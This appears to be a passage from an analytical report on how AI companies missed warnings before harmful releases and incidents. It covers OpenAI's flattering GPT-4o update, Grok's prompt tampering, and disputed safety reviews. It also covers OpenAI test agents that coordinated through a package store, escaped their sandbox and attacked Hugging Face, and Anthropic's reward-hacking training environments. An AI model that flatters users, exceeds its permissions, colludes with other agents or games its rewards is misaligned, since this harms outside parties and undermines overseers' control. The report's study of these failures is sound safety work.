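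Applying these findings to frontier developers requires a further inference. Nahar and colleagues deliberately included only six big technology companies among their 28 organisations. Ali and colleagues recruited from very large firms but disguised their names, so readers cannot tell whether any trained frontier models. The newest of the five studies came out in June 2023, and the technology has changed since. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026), a later interview study, includes questions about data written by models and about models that evaluate other models' work, topics that hardly figured in the earlier interviews.

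Frontier developers differ from these companies in ways that could make the problems milder. By 2025, safety tests at OpenAI could block a launch, which most of the ethics staff in these studies had no power to do. But OpenAI put trial users' approval of its April 2025 update ahead of expert testers' doubts, much as Ali and colleagues' participants had seen numbers given more weight than judgements. One release cannot establish that the pattern is common at OpenAI, let alone elsewhere. Anonymous interviews can rarely connect a warning to a particular release, which is one reason sworn testimony by former OpenAI staff is valuable.

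## Company statements and testimony on prompt changes and model releases

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. By Monday it was withdrawing the update because the model had started to flatter people. The interview studies could rarely link a warning to a particular release, but in this case OpenAI published an account of both the warning and the release. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has also explained several faults in its chatbot, Grok. Other disputed releases came up in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which former executives testified.

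### An update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

OpenAI's update to ChatGPT combined several changes, including new ways of using user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of users, and more recent data. Each change had looked like an improvement when staff tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the combination caused the damage.

One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to like answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

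Changes that are harmless alone can add up. Suppose, for illustration, that the main signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the scores 0.4 points in favour of flattery. After any one change, the candid answer still leads by 0.6 and training still favours it, but after all three the flattering answer leads by 0.2. An engineer who tests each change alone and checks only which answer scores higher will find nothing wrong. Measuring the lead would have given some warning, but OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery.

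OpenAI's standard tests of the combined model's behaviour generally gave good results. The company then ran an *A/B test*, which compares the reactions of users trying the new model with those of other users. The measures include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that had helped to train the model. The trial was therefore only partly independent of the training, and a model that had learned to win approval by flattery should do well on it.

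Researchers elsewhere at OpenAI were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Staff had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time, and the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged flattery. But nobody had turned any of this into a test that a new version had to pass.

The expert testers who doubted the update came closest to catching the fault, but some testers were more worried about the model's tone and style, and no one named flattery as the problem. Whoever decided to release the update gave favourable numbers more weight than the testers' vague unease, much as the multitask model would predict. OpenAI later called this decision "the wrong call".

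The launch of the update fails the first test for an unintended action, as Challenger's did, because someone with the authority to launch it did so. The choice of reward signals is a better candidate, since no leader is known to have ordered a more flattering model. If the chief executive had heard the testers' doubts, he accepted a risk that something was off, but not flattery in particular. Staff could have found the flattery beforehand, because a check for it was ordinary enough for OpenAI to start adding one within a week. Leaders would probably have rejected the model on seeing the result, since they withdrew it within days, although by then they had also seen how users reacted. The third test is the easiest to meet, because the people who understood emotional reliance had no part in the release, and the people who ran the release had user ratings to go by.

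Much of this would have stayed unknown if OpenAI had published only its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which came out a few days before the longer account. In it, OpenAI blamed its excessive focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but mentioned neither the testers' doubts nor the separate research on emotional reliance. The two explanations are compatible, but someone who read only the first would have thought the fault was purely technical.

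In the longer account, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, invented facts and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if they were hard to measure and the A/B tests looked good. It also planned to add a trial phase for volunteers in some cases. OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the changes to be subtle. It promised to announce even small updates in future and to include their known limitations.

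There is some evidence that OpenAI now stops launches. In October 2026 Tom Duff Gordon, one of its policy executives, told British MPs that it had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*, he said the model "didn't refuse enough" and had not progressed enough with *alignment*, the effort to make a model behave as its developers intend. Too few refusals could also have blocked a launch under the old rules. The concern about alignment is closer to what OpenAI promised in 2025, but Duff Gordon was defending the company's record and did not say who stopped the release or on what evidence.

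### Three explanations for Grok's behaviour

Grok answers questions on X, Musk's social network. In early 2025 it was naming Musk and Donald Trump as leading sources of misinformation there. Its answers then suddenly became milder. xAI admitted that someone had changed the system prompt to shield the two men. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), xAI attributed the change to an employee who had come from OpenAI. xAI removed the instruction, but Grok's answers to the same questions stayed milder than they had been before the change.

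The second episode began at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, when someone changed the prompt for Grok's replies on X. Grok then began adding claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa to its answers to unrelated questions, including one about a picture of a dog and another about a baseball player. In a statement the next day, which VentureBeat reproduced, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification", which it said broke company policy, and said the existing review process for prompt changes "was circumvented".

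xAI promised three remedies. It would publish Grok's system prompts, add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. The second is a form of *separation of duties*, a rule that no one person or team may both make and approve a change. Such a rule protects a company only if its software enforces it. xAI did not explain how the person had got around the old process. If any engineer could put a new prompt live and review was a matter of custom, "circumvented" may mean only that somebody did not ask.

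xAI also did not say who made the change or why. Others quickly filled in the missing details. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) used the word "rogue" in its headline, though xAI's statement does not. Grok generated a reply blaming "some rogue employee", which several people shared as a confession. But a chatbot has no inside knowledge of who edited its instructions, and Grok may have been rewording what people on X were already writing.

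The same caution applies to the instructions that Grok displayed when users asked for them, since a model can invent a prompt when asked to show it. The displayed instructions reportedly told Grok to distrust "mainstream narratives" in general. The Decoder suggested that this could explain why, on 15 May, Grok also cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. This is plausible, because a broad instruction can affect subjects its writer never considered. By 21 May Grok was relying on mainstream academic sources for both subjects.

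Despite the remedies, a worse episode followed on 8 July 2025, when Grok praised Adolf Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on X. xAI apologised four days later and blamed an update to the code that passes instructions to the model. The update was live for about 16 hours. It included instructions not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and to reflect the tone of the posts Grok was answering. xAI said these instructions led Grok to echo extremist posts. This time the company did not blame anyone for evading review.

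| | February 2025 | May 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | Shielded Musk and Trump from criticism | Raised "white genocide" in unrelated answers | Praised Hitler |
| xAI's explanation | An employee who had come from OpenAI | An unauthorised change that got around review | A code update containing bad instructions |
| Remedy | Removed the instruction | Published prompts, stricter review, constant monitoring | Removed the code, published a new prompt |
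| What followed | Answers stayed softer | The July episode, within two months | Further complaints about racist posts and sexual images |

The public had to take more of xAI's May explanation on trust, because it gave only a time of day and a general description. In July the company quoted the instructions responsible, so outsiders could judge whether they would produce such posts. Constant monitoring may have shortened the July episode, but Grok still posted for hours on a network with a very large audience.

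Critics think the changes reflected what Musk wanted. The Decoder pointed out that the February instruction protected him and that he had repeatedly promoted the claims about South Africa. It also found the published prompts an incomplete safeguard. Tests in April showed that Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. Further training could have that effect without changing the prompt. Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, replied "Good point" when someone asked the company to disclose such methods too.

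The pattern is suggestive but fits several explanations. Musk could have ordered the May change, an employee could have made it unasked, hoping to please him, or someone with strong views or a grudge could have acted alone. An owner who wanted Grok to take his side on South Africa had no obvious reason to make it do so in answers about baseball, which brought the company ridicule. This makes a carefully planned order less likely, but Musk could still have given the order carelessly.

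If Musk ordered the change, it was intended and fails the first test, whatever the written policy required. If an employee made the change to please him, the second test depends on what he would have approved. He might have welcomed the opinion but still rejected a prompt that pushed it into every conversation. In that case, the change would probably be an unintended action, because the employee's incentives and freedom to edit the prompt both contributed. Sabotage would meet the third test only if weak controls made it easy.

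xAI has, or had, the records that could settle this:

- the log showing which account changed the prompt, and whether a second person approved it
- the full text of the change and any tests run on it
- messages between the editor, the editor's managers and Musk in the preceding days
- what happened to the editor afterwards

The messages matter most because a log can show who made an edit without showing who asked for it. A dismissal alone would be weak evidence, since a company can dismiss someone for carrying out an embarrassing order badly.

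Of the three, the July incident is the most likely to have been unintended. Someone may well have meant Grok to be less politically correct, but xAI's leaders are very unlikely to have approved praise of Hitler. Running the new instructions on a sample of real posts would probably have exposed the problem. Whether the incident meets the third test depends on who could put such an update live and whether they had to test it first, which xAI did not disclose.

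Musk later admitted on the stand, in 2026, that he did not know what "safety cards" were, even though xAI issues them, according to *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial*. This does little to clear him of the May change, because an owner can ignore safety paperwork and still take a keen interest in a chatbot's politics. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) noted that the trial had not yet touched on Grok's racist posts or its sexual images of adults and children, so neither side had yet questioned him under oath about how xAI controls Grok.

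### Disputes over OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board

The trial produced more information about OpenAI's own release rules. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest partner, builds OpenAI's models into its products, and the two companies set up a Deployment Safety Board in 2021. The board had to review any model that passed certain ability thresholds before the model's first release. In a 2023 description of its safety policies, Microsoft wrote that the board had reviewed several advanced models, including GPT-4.

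In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on people in India through its search engine, Bing, without telling them. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) says that an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz in The New Yorker found that the test had bypassed the joint board. OpenAI had reportedly advised against it.

Microsoft's public statements about these events were unreliable. In February 2023 a spokesperson said that the company had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models", according to Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney*. That may be accurate, but it omits the later tests, which The Decoder dated to November 2022. Microsoft later denied to The New York Times that it had used GPT-4 in India, then confirmed that it had. Its claim that the board reviewed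 GPT-4 may also be true, since the review could have taken place after the test, but most readers would assume that the review came first.

For OpenAI, the test looks like an unintended action by a partner. OpenAI's leaders did not order it, and the advice against it suggests they would have refused. Microsoft had the model, a product to improve and the practical freedom to go ahead. The joint board had the right to review, but it did not control Microsoft's computers. It is unclear whether the test was also unintended for Microsoft, because a product team may have acted alone or senior executives may have approved it. If the executives approved it knowing that the board had not, Microsoft intended it.

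Madhyamam reports that OpenAI had advised against the test, but also that its leadership did not hear of the test at the time. These can both be true if the advice came from staff who did not tell their superiors. Tasha McCauley, a member of OpenAI's board, learned of the test informally after a board meeting at which Sam Altman, the chief executive, had not mentioned it. The researcher Jacob Hilton described the incident as "kind of completely ignored".

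The directors had another reason to doubt what they were told. In the winter of 2022, Altman said the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. These details come from *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises part of a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. ChatGPT's release that year also surprised the directors. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board was extremely concerned about a launch "without any semblance of board communication".

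The first two tests are ambiguous in these cases because they treat the leadership as one body, when a chief executive may intend a release that the directors know nothing about. Wells Fargo raised the same difficulty. A board can reasonably leave most launches to the chief executive, in which case an unannounced launch is within the rules, but it cannot reasonably rely on the chief executive to report whether he or she is following those rules.

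### What Murati and Altman told the court

Mira Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024 and managed its engineering, research, product and safety teams, according to Eastern Eye's *Mira Murati claims Sam Altman fostered rivalry among OpenAI executives*. In recorded testimony played in court in Oakland, California, on 6 May 2026, she said Sam Altman had told her that the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the Deployment Safety Board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no", as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Under Threat of Perjury*.

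Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel, and testified that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing", according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026). She observed this mismatch directly, but her answer of "no" is a judgement about Altman's honesty, which the mismatch alone doesn't establish. Kwon could have given Altman an ambiguous opinion, or Altman could have misremembered a clear one.

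According to Murati, the model did go through review, but Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 successor to GPT-4, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Molo put this to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour as an expert on charities. Piedmont Exedra's report of the day's hearing explained that Molo asked Schizer to assume that the facts were true. Schizer replied that no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. His answer therefore adds no evidence that OpenAI skipped the review.

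The conflict affects how to classify the case. If the board reviewed the model, there was no unreviewed release, and the episode was a near miss that Murati caught by checking with a lawyer. If the board did not review it, and Altman knew that no lawyer had cleared the model, he intended to bypass the rule. An honest misunderstanding between Altman and Kwon would be closer to an unintended action, though an unusual one, because the chief executive, rather than a subunit, had the wrong information. The board's dated record for the model would show whether a review took place and, if so, whether it came before the launch.

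Either way, the rule apparently allowed an executive who wanted a quick launch to pass on a legal exemption by word of mouth. If the board had required the exemption in writing from the lawyer who granted it, Altman's memory and honesty would have mattered much less.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified the day after the court played Murati's recording. She described the company's gradual shift from research towards products rather than a particular release. Her team, which studied the risks of AI more capable than today's, learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would dissolve it. She also worried that the directors who joined after the upheaval of November 2023 had less safety experience than those they replaced. Under cross-examination she accepted that commercial AI products needed huge amounts of computing power, but thought that OpenAI's mission did not necessarily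 require it. Her testimony makes it more plausible that OpenAI came to give product goals more weight and safety less, but it cannot show that any particular launch skipped a check.

In recorded testimony, McCauley said that OpenAI's structure relied on its leaders to keep the directors informed, and that by 2023 the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them. The board dismissed him that November. He returned within days, after most of the staff had threatened to leave.

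On the stand on 12 May, Altman denied that he had fostered a "toxic culture of lying" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* quotes him as saying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson". This general defence does not rebut Murati's account of the legal clearance. OpenAI argued that the lawsuit was mainly an attempt to damage a competitor of xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Musk's motive is a good reason to distrust his lawyers' framing, but it does not make Murati's recollection less accurate.

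KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury found for OpenAI and Altman and that Musk said he would appeal. The verdict does not settle the dispute about the safety board, because the case concerned whether OpenAI had betrayed its duties as a charity. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had kept the lawyers to that question, telling them "This is not a trial on the safety of AI", according to Local News Matters' *Musk v. Altman*.

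### How far to trust each kind of account

OpenAI published its longer account of the GPT-4o update a week after the release, while its engineers still had the test results. A witness testifying years later would probably not have been able to reconstruct the effect of several reward signals from memory. But a company chooses what to publish, and readers cannot cross-examine it. OpenAI did not name the person who overruled the testers, and xAI described its May prompt change only as directing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic.

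Such statements tend to be more credible when they embarrass the company making them. OpenAI had little to gain by revealing that its experts had sensed a problem and that it had launched anyway, so that admission is fairly credible. xAI's explanations in February and May shifted the blame from the company's leaders to an employee. They may be true, but a company would also say this if its owner had ordered the change, so they need support from records.

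Testimony connects people with decisions better than company statements do. Murati said who made the claim, which lawyer she checked it with and what she found. She could have been penalised for lying, and Kwon could have contradicted her. Murati now runs a rival AI company, which gives her a possible motive to harm OpenAI. But Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among top executives* (2026) reports that in 2023 she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors to justify dismissing him. Zilis has closer ties to Musk's side, since she works for another of his companies and is the mother of four of his children.

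Witnesses also answer only the questions lawyers ask, and a lawyer suing over a charity's duties has little reason to ask what a safety review found. Most people then read the answers in press reports, which can introduce errors. Bloomberg Government wrote that Murati had recalled Musk "creating chaos" among OpenAI's executives, whereas Khaleej Times reported that she was describing Altman.

Messages and minutes from the time would be stronger evidence than company statements or witnesses' memories, but few about these releases have become public, even after a lawsuit. Two weeks into the trial, a reporter in Bloomberg Government's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) had yet to see a "smoking-gun document", and the judge said the outcome would depend on whom the jurors believed.

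## Incident reports on internal training and testing

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. This case is much better documented than the disputed releases because OpenAI's computers had stored the agents' actions and written reasoning. OpenAI used these records in a technical report in August, which included a timeline accurate to the minute. It disclosed much less about its staff, but enough to show that several groups had seen part of the problem weeks earlier. Five days after the report, Anthropic published an account of flaws that had built up in its own training.

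### Who at OpenAI knew what before the attack

In the test, ExploitGym, a model has to find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI ran it in sandboxes, with some safeguards switched off to measure the most a model could do. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they could still fetch software packages from Artifactory, a program OpenAI ran on its own machines.

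The trouble began in training on 12 May, two months before the attack, when an agent that needed a missing file left a note in Artifactory, a package store, asking other agents for it. Others found such notes and added their own, which turned the store into a message board. By 26 May, agents had also used Artifactory to reach the internet, partly by using information from the board.

At about that time, an internal team noticed some cases of disallowed internet access and an agent using the board. Metz and Stone reported in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI knew of the internet access from late May, but "OpenAI" here means one team. The company has not named the team or disclosed whom it told.

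| Date in 2026 | Who | What they knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An unnamed team | An agent was using the message board, and agents had reached the internet | Not disclosed |
| 27 June | On-call responders | Agents in the hacking test were probing the research network and using the board | Advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Incident responders | An intruder had administrator control of Artifactory | Took it offline and began repairs |
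| 7 July | Leaders responsible for incident response | Artifactory had been compromised, but not that the board existed | Not disclosed, but cyber tests resumed |
| 17 July | Staff dealing with Hugging Face as a supplier | Hugging Face had announced a break-in | Asked whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19 July | Security staff | Internal accounts were behaving oddly | Began stopping the test within six hours |

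The decision on 27 June to let a hacking test continue is the hardest to understand. An automatic alert had worked, and the responders correctly traced it to agents using the message board during the test. OpenAI has not explained why the responders thought the test could go on. Perhaps they expected hacking during a hacking test, so the alert seemed explained once they had traced it to one. NASA's engineers similarly became used to scorched O-rings once they had an explanation for each.

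A week later, the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory until it stopped working. Responders discovered the intrusion, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses they had found, and rebuilt the service. They also reported one of the flaws to the firm that makes Artifactory. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board then and had not understood the significance of the agents' communication. Yet on-call responders had identified the board ten days earlier. The failure to share information therefore occurred within incident response as well as between teams, an example of structural secrecy.

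Without it, the leaders had reason to treat the intrusion as a software fault. Fixing the fault would be a good response to an intruder who had left, but OpenAI was about to give similar agents the same tasks again. Within about a day of the restart, agents had reached the internet by another route, and by that evening they had a new message board.

OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour in the week that followed. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had used the new board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took four private collections of source code.

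OpenAI noticed nothing for another six days. Its staff contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as customers worried about their own data. The alert on 19 July came only because agents had also attacked OpenAI's internal systems, which played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. If the agents had not attacked those systems, OpenAI might have learned of their role in the break-in from Hugging Face, whose investigators had already found the address of an OpenAI server.

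The restart on 7 July is the best candidate for an unintended action. No top leader is known to have ordered the tests to resume despite the message board, and people inside the company had the relevant facts. OpenAI accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It blocked ExploitGym entirely on 20 July, but by then it knew about the attack, so the block does not prove that leaders would have refused the restart on the earlier evidence. The third test is easier to meet, because the people handling the intrusion lacked information that another team and their own on-call staff had.

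The advice on 27 June is different because the responders already knew about the board and the probing, and judged the test safe enough to continue. If leadership would have made the same judgement, the decision fails the second test and was an ordinary mistake about risk.

### Why nobody read the agents' reasoning in time

The agents often described their plans openly in their chains of thought. OpenAI already used automatic monitors to check this kind of reasoning for problems, but had applied them mainly to the agents its staff used for coding, not to training and testing. OpenAI says this was the historical focus of its monitoring and gives no further reason.

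Differences in how the systems worked may explain why a developer would have a model monitor coding agents but not research agents. A coding agent works on the company's own code, where a mistake can do damage immediately. Research agents worked in sandboxes, and OpenAI relied on controls around the sandbox to contain them. A manager who believes a sandbox is sealed has little reason to pay for another model to read everything inside it. There was also a lot to read, since OpenAI's later review covered millions of runs.

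Another drawback of monitoring during training is that the model may learn to hide a bad plan instead of abandoning it if the monitor's verdict affects the reward. Anthropic had to adapt one of its monitors for this reason before using it in training. This risk would not explain why OpenAI did not monitor its tests of a finished model, since testing does not change the model.

OpenAI had removed safeguards from a test of dangerous abilities and did not make up for this by closely watching the agents' reasoning. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that the monitoring also failed to alert the researchers running the test, who were the people most likely to know what the agents were supposed to be doing.

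OpenAI estimates that its current reasoning monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible given how openly the agents reasoned, but OpenAI made it after studying the attack, and monitors tend to do better on cases their designers have already examined. An earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and the responders on 27 June had two weeks' notice. OpenAI has since written new escalation rules, including rules on who may stop a run.

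### A rare accident or a foreseeable one

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": some ExploitGym tasks seemed impossible, the agents kept trying for a long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from their assignments. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. OpenAI had trained its research model to be persistent, and it allowed some agents to reason for far longer than its products do. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to join the board.

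But these events were not independent, because a persistent agent with an impossible task is more likely than others to look for help, which it can find on a message board. The ExploitGym paper had also suggested that some tasks might be impossible. A similar combination had occurred in May, when an agent could not get the file it needed, kept trying, and left a note for others.

The number of agents also matters, because behaviour that is very rare in a single agent can be very likely to occur somewhere in a large test. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July and that one of them founded the main message board. If only one agent in 10,000 would do this unprompted, the chance that at least one of 20,000 agents does it is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 86%.

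In September, OpenAI disclosed six other cases of misbehaviour by its models. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*, the company told Axios that the incidents came from insufficient security controls and from models advancing faster than it had expected. This explanation is less reassuring because neither cause depends on an unlucky coincidence.

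Some of those cases also suggest that staff had other warnings at the time. OpenAI discovered two of them on 25 May, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. In one, a model had used someone's exposed access key without permission while looking up earnings figures. In the other, a model that had been asked about lakes had uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file. OpenAI had found models exceeding their permissions a day before agents reached the internet through Artifactory, although the people who found these cases may not have been on the team that saw the message board.

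The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI wrongly sees the problem as mostly prosaic. That criticism is partly unfair, since OpenAI describes faults in how it trained the model as well as in its security. He also complains that the technical report contains none of the employees' reasoning. That omission is a real gap, because the on-call responders' reasoning would explain what happened on 27 June.

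In September, OpenAI revealed that its newest model had broken through the new safeguards and reached the internet, and the company paused training of its most advanced models, according to a New York Times article reprinted by DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*. This strengthens the case for a deeper failure, because an incident caused by a rare combination of events should not have been followed by a similar one within months.

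More seriously, the same article reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the attack to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that no new security measures followed. OpenAI responded that it takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. The article discloses that the Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the newspaper's reporters saw the messages, so the evidence is stronger than the employees' recollections alone.

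If the executives understood the warning and put the release date first, they accepted the risk of weak monitoring. They may still not have known about the message board, because the article describes the emails as being about monitoring in general. In that case, the restart on 7 July could have been unintended even though the executives had knowingly accepted the poor monitoring behind it. The multitask model fits the exchange well, because anyone can see whether a release is late but not how many dangerous acts a monitor would have caught.

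California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "entirely foreseeable", saying OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta blamed a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the state also alleges OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had been escaping.

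*California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These were not 80 attacks on other companies, and some may have happened after July or come to light only afterwards. The figure makes it hard to call a loss of control rare, but it would support foreseeability only to the extent that OpenAI knew of such cases before the attack. No court has ruled on the claims.

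The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed that their models attacked other systems without the companies' knowledge. This is a fair defence against the charge that OpenAI's culture was uniquely bad. But if the other companies' cases resemble OpenAI's, it also weakens OpenAI's description of the attack as a rare confluence.

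A harm can be foreseeable to a company and still be unintended by its leaders. By 27 June, OpenAI's staff collectively knew that agents had reached the internet, that they were exchanging messages, and that agents in a hacking test were probing the network. Someone who knew all three facts could reasonably have expected an attack on an outside system, though probably not on Hugging Face in particular. OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone did. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, wrote that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. These two failures would need different remedies.

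Nobody outside OpenAI has checked its account of what its staff knew. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on its premises, but its investigation process was outside their scope and they did not see its technical report before publication. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their text, though they say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. In August, OpenAI was still reviewing its own processes. At the start of October it dismissed two researchers who had worked on its investigation, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). OpenAI accused them of mishandling information and did not link the dismissals to the incident. One of the two, Tomek Korbak, said OpenAI had told him he was dismissed because of how he communicated with METR.

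### Anthropic's backlog of training environments

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a problem that developed more slowly. The company had been developing tools to catch reward hacking since Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose cheating it had noticed only late in training. By early 2026 it was automatically reviewing every training environment before and during training, but staff were building environments faster than others could check them.

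In February, Anthropic staff noticed that Mythos Preview, a model still in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to earn a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments that had caused the behaviour, and resumed from an earlier version of the model. This worked because someone spotted the behaviour quickly and had the authority to discard expensive work.

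By spring, however, faulty environments were arriving faster than staff could filter or fix them. Automatic monitors could flag a suspicious environment, but a person had to decide whether the warning was right. Anthropic later found that reviewers had dismissed some valid warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training for longer.

False alarms could explain why reviewers dismissed valid warnings, even if they were not careless. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 of 1,000 environments are flawed, and that a monitor flags 90 of these along with a fifth of the sound ones. Reviewers then receive 270 warnings, of which 180 are false. A reviewer who correctly rejects two of every three warnings while the queue grows may well reject some of the valid ones too. Anthropic has acknowledged that its monitors need to be more precise, and it is also making warnings harder to dismiss.

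Anthropic tries not to reward or penalise what a model writes in its chain of thought, because doing so could teach the model to hide its real reasoning. The company nevertheless found that it had done this by accident in a fraction of its training runs. It traced the problem to several misconfigurations in the software that ran the environments, where messy code had accumulated.

This accidental training clearly meets the first two tests for an unintended action, since it broke a rule that Anthropic works hard to follow. It is less certain whether it meets the third. Code that many people change and nobody fully understands is often an organisational problem, but Anthropic has not disclosed who was responsible for the software or whether anyone had warned about it.

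In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production training environments for about a month. Specialist teams rebuilt the software and the review process, while the people who had built each environment tested and repaired it. During the freeze, the company flagged more than 10% of its production environments because they allowed reward hacking, were broken, or were misconfigured. Each repaired environment had to be recertified before it could be used in another training run.

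The share of flawed environments is hard to interpret because Anthropic gave neither the total number nor the severity of the faults. Severity matters because a broken task may only waste computing time, while one that rewards cheating can change how a model behaves. After the freeze, Anthropic reported in the system card for a later model, Fable 5.1, that about half of one type of environment encouraged or allowed reward hacking. The April review may have missed these faults, or staff may have introduced them afterwards.

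Anthropic's leaders eventually stopped work to deal with the backlog, which suggests that they would not have approved the flawed environments had they known about each one. But they may have known for some time that checks were falling behind. For as long as they knew this and kept adding environments, they were accepting some of the risk. Anthropic does not say when senior managers first heard about the backlog.

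The company suspects that its spending on quality control prevented more serious incidents. It had a motive to emphasise this, because a month earlier it had disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems during a partner's tests. Its admission that reviewers wrongly dismissed warnings is more credible because it is embarrassing.

### Separating the organisation from the model

A company can cause an incident by leaving a sandbox badly sealed, but only if the model has a disposition to go through the gap, meaning a tendency it shows in many situations. A researcher could separate the two causes by changing either the conditions or the model and keeping the other the same.

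OpenAI came close to making the first of these comparisons. After the attack, it measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym. Such attempts could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and supporting software that OpenAI uses in its products. This preliminary result suggests that the company's choice of test conditions mattered a great deal. But an agent that needs suitable instructions to keep it from attacking other people's computers still has a dangerous disposition.

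The second comparison, between the two models that took part in the attack, is less controlled. The internal research model did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol also joined the message board, and one of its agents ran code on a Hugging Face server. The difference in their behaviour suggests that their dispositions differ, but OpenAI gave its agents varying amounts of reasoning and has not published a comparison of the two models under identical conditions.

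The agents' reasoning is better evidence about their disposition. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the other agents. Over 90% of the 533 agents on the message board while the attack was spreading quickly took part. These agents were not typical, since most agents launched never found the board, and many that did had impossible tasks.

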